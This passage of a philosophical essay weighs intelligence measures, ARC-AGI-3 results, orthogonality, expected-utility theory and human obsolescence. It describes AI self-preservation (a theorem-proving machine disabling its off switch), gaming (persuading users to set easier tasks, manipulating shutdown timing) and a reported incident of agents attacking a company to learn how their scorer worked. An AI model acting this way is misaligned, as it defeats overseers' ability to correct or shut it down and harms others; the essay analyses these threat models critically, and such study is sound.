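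So no machine can be better than us at everything. Bostrom avoids this problem by defining superintelligence in terms of virtually all domains "of interest", which leaves people to pick the domains. This is reasonable, since the environments in these proofs are contrived and a machine that beat us at science, war and trade would have surpassed us for most practical purposes. But the ranking then depends on what people care about, which makes it an odd choice for an independent standard of human worth.

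Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank on their scale. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. In an interview with The World of Intelligence (2005), Legg described human intelligence as a specific case of a more global concept.

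### Two scores for the same machine

Practical tests use a limited set of tasks, and their results depend on how the testers connect the machine to those tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which makes the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent under one set-up and 99.9 per cent under another.

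The lower score comes from the Standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only its own notes. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The choice of set-up affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent using the adapter, far above its best Standard result.

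ARC Prize treats the Standard set-up as the fair way to compare models from different companies. It isn't obviously fair for comparing a model with a person, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Someone who had to play from written notes alone would probably do worse too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings open to all users but not software custom-made for the benchmark.

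An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent under the official set-up and 38.3 per cent with two extra settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by Sol's low scores because the model had already solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these figures come from different set-ups. Under the same set-up, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

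ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games, so the more interesting measure is how many moves they need. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of moves among the players who completed it, so this compares Astra with the more successful players. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

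ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Whether Astra was more efficient than people depends on how efficiency is measured. Astra used fewer moves, but people probably used far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000 in all. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life.

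Even so, the result matters to anyone who thought human worth depended on being best at this sort of task. Machines were far behind people on this test when it appeared in March 2026, and six months later one had overtaken the typical successful player. It would be strange to say the 500 volunteers were worth less in September than in March.

### Whether the threat argument uses two senses of "intelligence"

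The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defended it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at choosing means to any given end. The thesis matters to the threat argument because it counters the objection that a machine clever enough to outwit us would also be wise enough to treat us well.

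Legg and Hutter's measure fits the thesis well. The environment supplies the goal through its rewards, and the score doesn't depend on whether that goal is good. An agent that earns its rewards by curing diseases can score the same as one that earns them by spreading diseases. This shows only that one definition of intelligence leaves the goal open, which doesn't prove the thesis. The methods people use to build machines might still produce some goals much more often than others.

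Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), argue that the threat argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, its first premise, that AI may reach a superintelligent level at which humans lose control, requires general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to question whether one's goals are worth pursuing. Its second premise, the orthogonality thesis, requires instrumental intelligence, because an agent that can question its goals may well give them up. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow if the premises use the word in different senses, and at least one premise is false if they use it in the same sense.

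Defenders of the threat argument can reply that instrumental skill is enough for both premises. To take control from us, a machine would have to predict our actions, make better plans, persuade people and build things. None of this requires it to evaluate whether its goal is worth having. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without evaluating whether chess is worth playing. Many different goals would also give the machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

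Müller and Cannon have a point about how much this skill would involve. To outwit humanity, a machine would have to question its assumptions and see problems in new ways, because the world doesn't have fixed rules as chess does. It would be odd if such a machine could question everything except its own goals, but it could question a goal without giving it up. It would have to judge its goals by some standard, and if that standard comes from the goals it already has, they may pass. Like a con man who understands trust, it could also understand human values very well without sharing them.

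The dispute here depends on an old disagreement about reason. Kantians think that reason itself rules out some ends for a fully rational being. If they are right, the orthogonality thesis is false of such beings, but a machine could be dangerous without being fully rational in the Kantian sense. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, though they don't attribute this to superintelligence. Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, similarly expects the destruction to come mainly through misuse.

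The reply seems good enough to save the threat argument, provided its defenders use "intelligence" only in the narrow sense. A machine with enormous instrumental skill would be more powerful than us, as a flood can be, but that is no reason to think of it as a better kind of being. The succession argument, however, depends on such a reason, and the narrow definition can't provide one because it treats all goals alike.

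### Critics who put the human core elsewhere

Legg and Hutter never offered their measure of intelligence as an account of human worth. When critics object that it leaves out consciousness, emotion or the soul, Legg and Hutter reply that these things matter for their purpose only if they affect performance, and that saying so does not deny that they exist. The critics are really objecting to the further step of judging human beings by such a measure.

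In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor argues that calling an AI system "superhuman" suggests that a human being is nothing more than a performer of tasks. She says the word means "human, but more so". Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and hopes as we do, only more intensely. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us. For Vallor, an AI system that feels nothing and merely does better on a range of tasks is more like the cheetah. She makes the same complaint about OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence by whether systems outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", a category that leaves out activities such as playing with your child.

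In 2023 Vallor put this objection to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of losing control to superhuman AI. He asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why silicon couldn't perform the same computations. Bengio was talking about what machines could do in principle, while Vallor wanted him to admit that current systems lack most of what a human mind has, so they could both be right. People also use "superhuman" more narrowly than she allows, as when they speak of superhuman strength without implying superiority in other human capacities. But Vallor agrees with Bengio about the dangers of unreliable AI in critical infrastructure and defence. Her objection applies to anyone who concludes from a task score that people are obsolete, and doesn't count against the argument that AI is a threat.

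The philosopher Sasha Mudd reaches a similar conclusion by considering education. She argues in Prospect that people value AI for its outputs, but human intelligence partly for the learning that produces it. Working something out teaches us to tolerate frustration, weigh evidence and examine our prejudices. If we cared only about the answers, human intelligence would easily come to seem obsolete. This argument doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything. Mudd also says that present AI predicts without explaining. That claim looks weaker now, because ARC Prize reports that Astra represented the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and used them to plan its moves.

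The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski adds AI to a list of humanity's humiliations in *Die vierte Kränkung* (2026), roughly "the fourth humiliation", which a Bloomberg columnist summarises in Mint. Sigmund Freud wrote in 1917 that science had humiliated humanity three times: Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin gave us the same ancestors as apes, and Freud himself showed that the unconscious largely governs our minds. Safranski's fourth humiliation is that machines we made will outdo us in intelligence. He thinks this corrects the mistaken belief that intelligence is what makes us special. In his view, we are special because of *Geist*, or spirit, the inner life of a being that suffers, hopes and fears. He calls humans "living spirit" and AI "dead spirit", and worries that people will take the imitation for the real thing, like the young man in E.T.A. Hoffmann's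 *The Sandman* who falls in love with an automaton.

The columnist replies that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious, although scientists are only beginning to understand what consciousness is. Safranski could be wrong about this and still be right that intelligence and spirit are different things. But the difference protects our special place only as long as no machine has both, so the comfort he offers depends on that assumption.

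An essayist in Aeon gives up that protection. The essayist wants to separate intelligence, consciousness and personhood, which people often confuse when they argue about whether machines can be like us. Following Kant and Hegel, the essayist places human uniqueness in freedom, but treats freedom as something we can analyse into its parts and perhaps build. "Spiritual machines" might one day share what makes humans special and join us in the pursuit of truth, beauty and right.

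### A distinction or a retreat

People who now say that the human core is feeling, spirit, or freedom may only be naming whatever machines haven't managed yet. Descartes could treat conversation as the mark of a human being when machines couldn't talk. Legg and Hutter recall that people once regarded memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of human intelligence, before both became trivial for computers.

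Xie's article is more open to the suspicion than the others. His main argument is that AI can choose means but has no values of its own. He adds a long list of things that machines lack, including intuition, common sense, dexterous hands, a grasp of puns and the ability to adapt to new situations. The last already looks doubtful after ARC-AGI-3. Machines may well lack some of the others for decades, but a list of present weaknesses can't support his conclusion that AI will *never* replace humanity. It also doesn't explain why dexterous hands should matter to what a human being is worth.

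Changing one's mind in response to a machine can still be sensible. People may have admired skill at arithmetic because they assumed it took a reflective mind. The pocket calculator showed that it doesn't, so they had a good reason to stop treating arithmetic as a sign of one. It helps to ask whether someone would keep their criterion if a machine met it. The Aeon essayist says yes. Vallor's account of Superman commits her to much the same answer, since a machine that loved and grieved would have what she says today's systems lack. Safranski's position is harder to judge because he doesn't seem to allow for that possibility.

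The idea that feeling matters also predates any embarrassment about computers. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer. But if the capacity to suffer and fear is what matters, dogs and cattle have it too, and humans are no longer special in the way Safranski wants. He uses inner life to separate humans from machines, but to separate them from animals as well he also needs reason, which philosophers used for that purpose. The combination may describe humans correctly, but it seems chosen to justify a special status we had already claimed.

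Psychologists have some evidence that ordinary people change their view of what is essential to being human when they learn about advances in AI. In experiments reported in *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin had some participants read about these advances, then asked all participants to rate how essential various attributes are to being human. Some were attributes that people tend to think AI can share, such as using logic, and others seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour. Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had not.

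One explanation is that people feel machines threaten human distinctiveness, and defend it by putting more weight on what machines still lack. But the word "essential" is ambiguous, and the participants may have taken it to mean "what sets us apart". In that case, learning that machines can do more gives them a good reason to change their ratings, because fewer traits now set us apart. The experiments therefore don't show that people were irrational, or that Vallor and Safranski are wrong. They do suggest that we should be careful about treating people's sense of the human essence as evidence of something fixed, if an article about technology can shift it.

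This also explains why the search for a unique trait keeps disappointing. Whether a trait is unique depends on what else exists, which engineers can change, but its value need not depend on that. For example, if friendship is worth having, it will still be worth having when machines have friends.

### The replacement futures under each measure

If a being's standing depended only on its intelligence, replacing humans with unconscious machines would be as good as replacing them with conscious ones, as long as the machines performed equally well. Legg and Hutter's measure would give both the same score. Both futures would also be better than stasis, in which humans remain the most intelligent beings on Earth. Most people would find it hard to accept that a planet of brilliant machines that feel nothing is better than the present one, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence is the right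 measure.

For Safranski, replacing humans with unconscious machines would leave only dead spirit, and it is hard to see why he should prefer that to extinction. His contrast between living and dead spirit was not made for conscious machines. If they really suffer, hope and fear, he has to count them as living spirit or find a further reason for leaving them out. By Vallor's definition, machines with richer love and deeper grief than ours would be "superhuman", a result she might not expect.

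In Mudd's view, comfortable dependence on machines carries a danger that testing their intelligence would not reveal. People who can get any answer at once may stop learning, and so lose the patience and judgment that learning teaches. They could still choose to learn, just as people still walk up mountains that have a cable car, and someone could work through a proof that a machine finished long ago. But they would need a reason to do the work other than needing the answer.

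## Humans and machines as maximisers of goals

We can't tell from a machine's score on an intelligence test how it would act outside the test. People who argue that superintelligent machines are a threat need an account of how those machines would act, and they usually borrow one from economics, in which an agent has preferences about outcomes and acts to satisfy them as well as it can. AI researchers apply this model both to the machine, whose behaviour they want to predict, and to the people whose wishes they want it to serve, so they are taking a view of human beings as well as of machines.

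### Four conditions on preference

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the model its standard form in 1944. They asked when a single number for each outcome, its utility, is enough to describe an agent's choices, including choices between gambles. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains roughly as follows:

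- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, this doesn't change when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

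An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. To find the expected utility of a gamble L, multiply the utility of each possible outcome o by its probability and add up the results:

EU(L) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she likes Bangkok exactly as much as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4, and these numbers describe her preferences equally well. The numbers don't measure pleasure, since another traveller could have the same ones and dislike all three cities. The theorem doesn't require the agent to feel or calculate anything, so the model can describe an unconscious machine as easily as a person.

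Real people often break the conditions. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with choices like the following. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But many also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The only difference is that both options in the first choice include an extra 66 per cent chance of $2,400, which should not affect people's preferences if they satisfy independence.

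Defenders of the model can reply that it describes how a rational agent would choose, and that agents who break the conditions end up worse off by their own standards. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates this with an academic in 1955 whose dean offers him three contracts. A full professorship pays $5,000, an associate professorship $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the better title is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up. He starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to move up to associate, and another $20 to return to full. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same swaps.

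An academic who saw this coming would take the assistant post and refuse the next swap. But the dean can change the scheme by offering to let the academic settle on the full professorship now for $20. If the academic doesn't pay, the dean will offer him the associate post, and if he refuses that too, he can choose between the assistant post and the full professorship. The academic reasons backwards. At the last step he would choose the assistant post. He prefers the associate post to that, so he would accept the associate post if offered it. Refusing to pay therefore leads to the associate post, and he would rather have the full professorship with $20 less. He pays, although he could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing both offers.

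The argument works well against circular preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues report in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI safety researchers have traditionally drawn a much wider conclusion from such arguments, namely that advanced AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers.

### Two careers and a small pay rise

Completeness is the condition that philosophers doubt most. Suppose a graduate can become a schoolteacher or a botanist, and after long thought she prefers neither. Then the school offers an extra £300 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would make her choose teaching. Instead, she prefers the better-paid teaching job to the original one, but still can't rank either above or below botany. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

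If an economist defines preference as whatever a person chooses, then someone who has to pick between two careers reveals her preference by picking one. This makes completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, true by definition, but it doesn't show that she judged one career to be better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think rationality constrains only the judgments a person actually makes and doesn't require her to judge every pair of options. Most decision theorists ask only that she could fill in the gaps without contradicting herself.

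Gaps do seem to expose her to a money pump. Suppose she holds the teaching job with the extra £300. She swaps it for the botany job, then swaps botany for the teaching job without the £300. Each swap is permissible because she doesn't prefer either job in the pair, yet she ends up with something worse, by her own standards, than what she started with.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows agents must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain his reply to the money pump, an agent can make it a rule to refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The graduate would then refuse the second swap. Refusing goes against none of her preferences, since she doesn't prefer the lower-paid teaching job to botany.

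Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind because he thinks only the options still available should matter to a choice, so the better-paid job she gave up is now a sunk cost. From this principle and several others, he constructs a longer series of offers in which even a cautious agent with gaps pays at the outset for something it could have kept. But his argument for completeness fails if past refusals may guide later choices, and remembering what one gave up does not seem irrational when it prevents a loss and has no drawbacks. Gaps may cause other problems, however. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that plausible decision theories that allow gaps must violate either transitivity or the principle that one shouldn't rank an option below another if it never does worse.

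### Why many goals make survival useful

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would acquire some of the same intermediate goals. This claim, which Bostrom later developed, is called instrumental convergence. Suppose a machine's only goal is to prove theorems, and it expects to prove 100 this year if it keeps running. If there is a 10 per cent chance that its owners will switch it off on the first day, it can expect to prove only 90. Disabling the switch would take as long as proving two theorems, so it could then expect to prove 98. A machine that maximises expected theorems therefore disables the switch, though it neither fears death nor wants freedom. The same reasoning applies if its goal is to make paperclips or cure patients. Money, computers and influence would help with any of these goals. So would preventing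 people from changing the goal, since a machine that no longer aimed to prove theorems would prove fewer of them.

The result still depends on the goal. A machine that only has to find a route across town gains nothing by running for another year. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite proofs that maximisers with a wide range of utility functions seek power over their environment, but those functions have no time limit. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, points out that Omohundro's argument applies only to machines that improve themselves and pursue utility, in circumstances such as a free market.

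The theorem can't fill this gap, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A machine that does nothing, for example, maximises the function that gives 1 to doing nothing and 0 to everything else. Saying that a superintelligence will maximise expected utility therefore predicts very little until someone specifies the utility function. The threat argument also needs the claim that people are likely to build machines with open-ended goals about the world. Whether that is true depends on how people train machines and what they want them for.

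Rejecting completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options, weakens the threat argument less than one might expect. A graduate who can't rank two careers still prefers both to being dead or penniless. A machine could be unable to rank proving theorems against curing patients and still find that electricity helps with both. Its inability to rank options would remove its interest in survival only if it applied to the choice between continuing to run and being switched off.

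Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following work by Thornley, suggest designing machines with incomplete preferences. Their machine would have complete preferences only among outcomes with the same schedule of tasks. It would have no preference between different schedules, including ones that end early, so it would have no reliable tendency to extend its own operation or choose its own work. A machine that instead maximised its total points for whatever tasks its user set would do each task well, but it would also have a reason to persuade the user to set easier ones.

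One objection to this is that a machine with no preference between shutting down early and finishing a long job can still have an interest in controlling when it shuts down, which its designers may not want. Suppose that before deciding, it learns whether the long job would go well, which has a 90 per cent chance, or badly. If it decides by tossing a coin, the chances are 45 per cent for a good long job, 5 per cent for a bad one and 50 per cent for shutdown. If it instead always shuts down after bad news, and four times in nine after good news, the chance of shutdown is still 50 per cent, but the chance of a good long job rises to 50 per cent. The machine gets a better result without running more often. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how to build such preferences into machines at scale.

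### Human good as a set of preferences

Applied to people, the model gives the machine the aim of finding out what they prefer and giving them as much of it as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "preferentist" and think it dominates research on aligning AI with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a later review of 94 papers in the field, supports this view. It found that most of the papers don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

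To learn preferences from choices, a machine needs a theory of how people choose. Researchers commonly assume that people tend to pick what has more utility for them, but make mistakes:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility for her, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If two options have utilities of 1 and 0, a person with β = 0 chooses at random, one with β = 2 picks the better option about 88 per cent of the time, and one with a very high β almost always picks it. The machine infers the utilities from the choices it observes.

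But the machine can't tell from choices alone whether someone is rational. Suppose another person has utilities of 0 and 1, the reverse of the first person's, and β = −2, so she tends to pick what she likes less. She will also choose the first option 88 per cent of the time. Nobody would believe this about an actual person, but a researcher who rules it out is relying on a prior belief about what people are like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general result, that even a bias towards simpler explanations doesn't rule out such anti-rational people. They suggest assuming instead that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention.

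Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that preferences aren't basic. People prefer one film to another because it is funnier, or one job because it is more useful to others. Knowing how someone ranks the options, without knowing why, is little help in predicting what they would endorse in a new situation. The researchers would rather model a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs these judgments against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't complete the second stage. In their example, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If a machine gives each option a number, it imposes a ranking that she hasn't made.

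Preferences also change, partly because people adapt to what they can get. A machine that aims to satisfy preferences can therefore change either the world or the people. One remedy is to aim at what a person would want if she knew more and thought harder, which is roughly coherent extrapolated volition for one person. This deals with mistakes, but someone who takes up a new way of life hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake, and her old and new preferences may be equally well informed.

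Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. A preferentist can reply that the negotiators will be guided by their preferences, and ask where the standards get their authority if not from what people want. This reply has some force, but it doesn't justify returning to the original model, because people in a negotiation give reasons and can accept a rule as fair even though each of them would have preferred a different one. The preferentist can also say that a utility function is a useful approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, but not for assisting someone across her whole life.

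Suppose people would prefer to run their own societies, but machines run them instead. Under the preference model, this counts against the arrangement, even if everyone is healthy and cheerful. Two generations later, people have grown comfortable with their dependence and no longer want to decide anything important. By the model's standard, nothing is wrong now, although the machines decide as much as before. The model gives no way to judge whether the change in people was itself a loss, unless it counts the wishes of earlier generations or adds a standard other than preference, such as the value of self-direction.

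### Whether the threat argument projects human nature

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that people who fear a machine takeover read the psychology of dominant males into the idea of intelligence. Humans acquired their intelligence through natural selection, which is competitive, so ours comes with a desire for status and power. Engineers could build intelligence without that desire. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same argument in 2019. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested in 2017 that technology executives imagine a machine pursuing a single goal at any cost because their own companies pursue growth that way. Pär Segerdahl, a philosopher who edits the Ethics Blog, makes a similar criticism of people who want to monitor and control the machines. He thinks they display the same self-assertive intelligence that they fear, because they treat every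 threat as external and never examine themselves.

Projection may explain why some people find the threat argument convincing, but it can't show that the argument is wrong. Its defenders can also say that they never assumed machines would want to dominate. Eden reports that nearly all careful accounts of the risk reject the hostile robots of film and worry about indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without meaning to. Similarly, the theorem-proving machine disables its off switch because running longer serves its goal. To be a threat, a machine needs only a goal that takes no account of people's interests and the power to pursue it.

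This reply works against Pinker and LeCun insofar as they object to an assumed lust for power. It is less effective against Chiang, who objects to the assumption that a machine would pursue a goal single-mindedly. Intelligence doesn't require insatiable pursuit of one goal and indifference to everything else, and most intelligent people don't behave that way. Defenders of the threat argument therefore have to give a reason to expect such behaviour in machines. Chiang's own comparison with companies provides one, because companies build these machines. If companies under pressure to grow train machines to maximise some measure, the machines might acquire some of the companies' single-mindedness, even though evolution never gave them a competitive instinct. Machines that learn by imitating human writing could also pick up human rivalry from it.

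Some recent evidence bears on whether such behaviour requires a desire for power. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the program scoring their work was implemented. This supports the claim that agents can do serious harm to get something merely useful to a task. It doesn't show that these agents had a lasting drive to survive or gain power, and a single incident can't establish whether most goals would lead to such behaviour. The motive is also the investigators' reconstruction, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

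### Humans and gorillas

Bostrom, and later the computer scientist Stuart Russell, compared our position after superintelligence with that of gorillas today. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on our actions than on their own. The usual explanation is that our ancestors became somewhat more intelligent than other apes. Eden quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg's view that "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination" made the difference.

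Part of this history applies to machines. People endangered gorillas mostly without hating them, by clearing forests, hunting for meat and spreading disease, so the case supports the claim that indifference is enough to endanger a species. It also shows that a species can lose control of its future without fighting for it. The gorillas had no say in the plans that affected them and couldn't have understood them.

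Sandberg's mention of coordination points to a weakness in the comparison. A person alone in a forest with a gorilla has little power over it, however clever he is. Humans came to dominate through language, tools and large groups, which built up knowledge over thousands of generations. Some groups of humans also conquered others without being any more intelligent, because they had better weapons or carried diseases the others had no resistance to. This history suggests that intelligence gives power when it comes with cooperation and material means. Machines might acquire these much faster than we did, since they can copy and share what they have learned, but the analogy doesn't show that they will.

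Human motives don't automatically carry over to machines. Humans need food and land, want children, and compete for status, and these motives brought us into conflict with gorillas over the same forests. A machine needs a forest only if its goal requires one. Instrumental convergence gives machines another reason to compete for resources, since electricity, metal and space are useful for many goals, but it applies only to open-ended goals, and the gorilla analogy can't show that a machine will have one.

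The biggest difference is that gorillas didn't make humans, so they had no chance to influence what humans would want, test early humans for dangerous tendencies, or stop making them. People can do all of this with machines, at least for now. The comparison would be closer if people stopped trying, or if the machines became able to deceive the people testing them.

The analogy is evidence for the threat argument's second premise, that a superior intellect with other goals will displace us, but not for any claim about how bad that would be. It also doesn't show that displacement has to end in extinction. The number of mountain gorillas has risen to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes superintelligent machines would look after us, but the gorillas had no part in the decision, and people could still reverse it.

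## Usefulness and what it is to be obsolete

Machines might look after people as carefully as conservationists look after mountain gorillas and still leave them with nothing useful to do. According to the obsolescence argument, human life would then lose its point, even though nobody had been harmed. We normally call things like typewriters and fax machines obsolete, so to judge the argument we need to know what the word means when applied to a person.

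### A mismatch with outside standards

In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, Danaher defines obsolescence as the state of no longer being useful or used. Whether something is obsolete depends on its surroundings as well as its own condition. A thirty-year-old computer may still run its word processor, but it can't take new software or exchange files with newer machines. He argues that people become obsolete in the same way, through a mismatch with the society around them. Scientific and military research once relied on "human computers", people who did arithmetic in their heads or on paper. Their skill didn't decline, but digital machines raised the expected performance beyond anything a person could reach, so demand for the skill disappeared and nobody had a reason to teach it.

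Danaher describes three ways a mismatch can arise. A person's capacities can decline through accident, illness or old age. The standards can change, as they have for Catholic priests in countries where the Church has lost influence. Or rivals can improve, as they did for the human computers. He knows that listing old age and disability here sounds offensive, and asks readers to take "obsolete" as a neutral description of how well capacities fit standards. How badly a mismatch affects someone depends on how fast it comes, whether they can retrain, and whether society can find another outlet for their abilities.

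Under Danaher's definition, something is obsolete if it can no longer meet the standard, or if it is merely no longer the most efficient means of meeting it. These conditions are quite different. The second-best surgeon in a city still saves lives, and nobody would call her obsolete. A better performer makes others useless only if it has time to do all the work, which machines might have but humans never do.

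He also separates actual obsolescence from perceived obsolescence, in which people only believe that someone can't meet the standard. Either kind can be narrow, affecting a few skills, or general, affecting nearly all of them. This gives four forms:

| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Human computers after digital machines arrived | An older worker whom employers wrongly assume to be incapable of a job |
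| **General** | Danaher doubts that this is possible | An elderly person whose family thinks they have nothing left to contribute |

### Chess after computers

Danaher gives two reasons for doubting that people could become obsolete in general. One is that people don't serve a fixed number of purposes. When they lose one, they find or invent another, and there is no obvious limit to how many they can have. The other is that people value some activities mainly for their own sake rather than for what they produce. His example is chess. Computers have long played better than any human, so people are obsolete as a means of producing good chess moves, but they still play, train hard and get a lot of satisfaction from it.

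Figures in a Nautilus essay support him. It reports that more people play chess now than ever before and that Chess.com has passed 150 million members, even though the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Top players now use chess programs as coaches. The essay also says that the marathon survives, although a car covers the distance far faster, because the race was never a means of transport.

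The argument about chess is better than the one about unlimited purposes. Even if people can always think of a new purpose, a sufficiently versatile machine might serve each one better as soon as they thought of it, so there might be no purpose that needs a human. The chess argument avoids this problem because someone who wants to play chess doesn't get what they want if a machine makes the moves for them.

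Danaher adds three qualifications, which may explain why his abstract calls actual general obsolescence incoherent while the article rates it only as "uncertain". First, an individual can lose nearly every capacity, as someone in a persistent vegetative state has, though he thinks such cases are rare and unlikely to result from technological change. Second, societies may adapt too slowly. Where life revolves around paid work, someone no employer needs may have nothing to do in practice, whatever they could do in principle. Third, people can fall behind even in activities they value for their own sake if other people become much better at them.

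Machines could also cause this last kind of trouble. Danaher names friendship and family life as areas that obsolescence doesn't affect, since people don't value them mainly for their results. But friendship depends on other people wanting it too. If everyone a man knows comes to prefer the company of machines, he will have no friends, even though he is as capable of friendship as ever.

Perceived general obsolescence doesn't raise the same doubts, because it only requires people to believe mistakenly that they are obsolete. Danaher points out that people in Western societies already tend to assume the elderly have nothing to contribute. Old people may come to believe this themselves and stop looking for things they could do.

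### AI researchers in 2026

AI research is a useful case for these distinctions because the people who build the machines are now among those the machines might replace. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. That month OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

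If Anthropic's figure is roughly right, leading a certain kind of research project may be becoming obsolete as a human task, as pen-and-paper arithmetic did. This obsolescence would be actual but narrow, and caused by improving rivals. But we can't tell from a share how many people the company needs. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 projects and people lead 99 of them. Six months later it runs 200, and Claude leads 26 per cent. People now lead 148, about 50 per cent more than before. The figure also doesn't establish that Claude leads these projects better than a person would.

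OpenAI's statement could be true for two reasons. Machines may still be bad at deciding what is worth investigating, in which case people will keep this job until machines improve. Or the company may want people to decide, regardless of who would do it better. In that case, human judgment is part of the standard, and a machine wouldn't meet it however clever it was.

People may come to believe they are obsolete before they actually are. A student who reads that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research might conclude that training as a researcher is pointless. If many students do so, fewer people will be able to lead projects or check the machines' work, and the mistaken belief will have helped make itself true.

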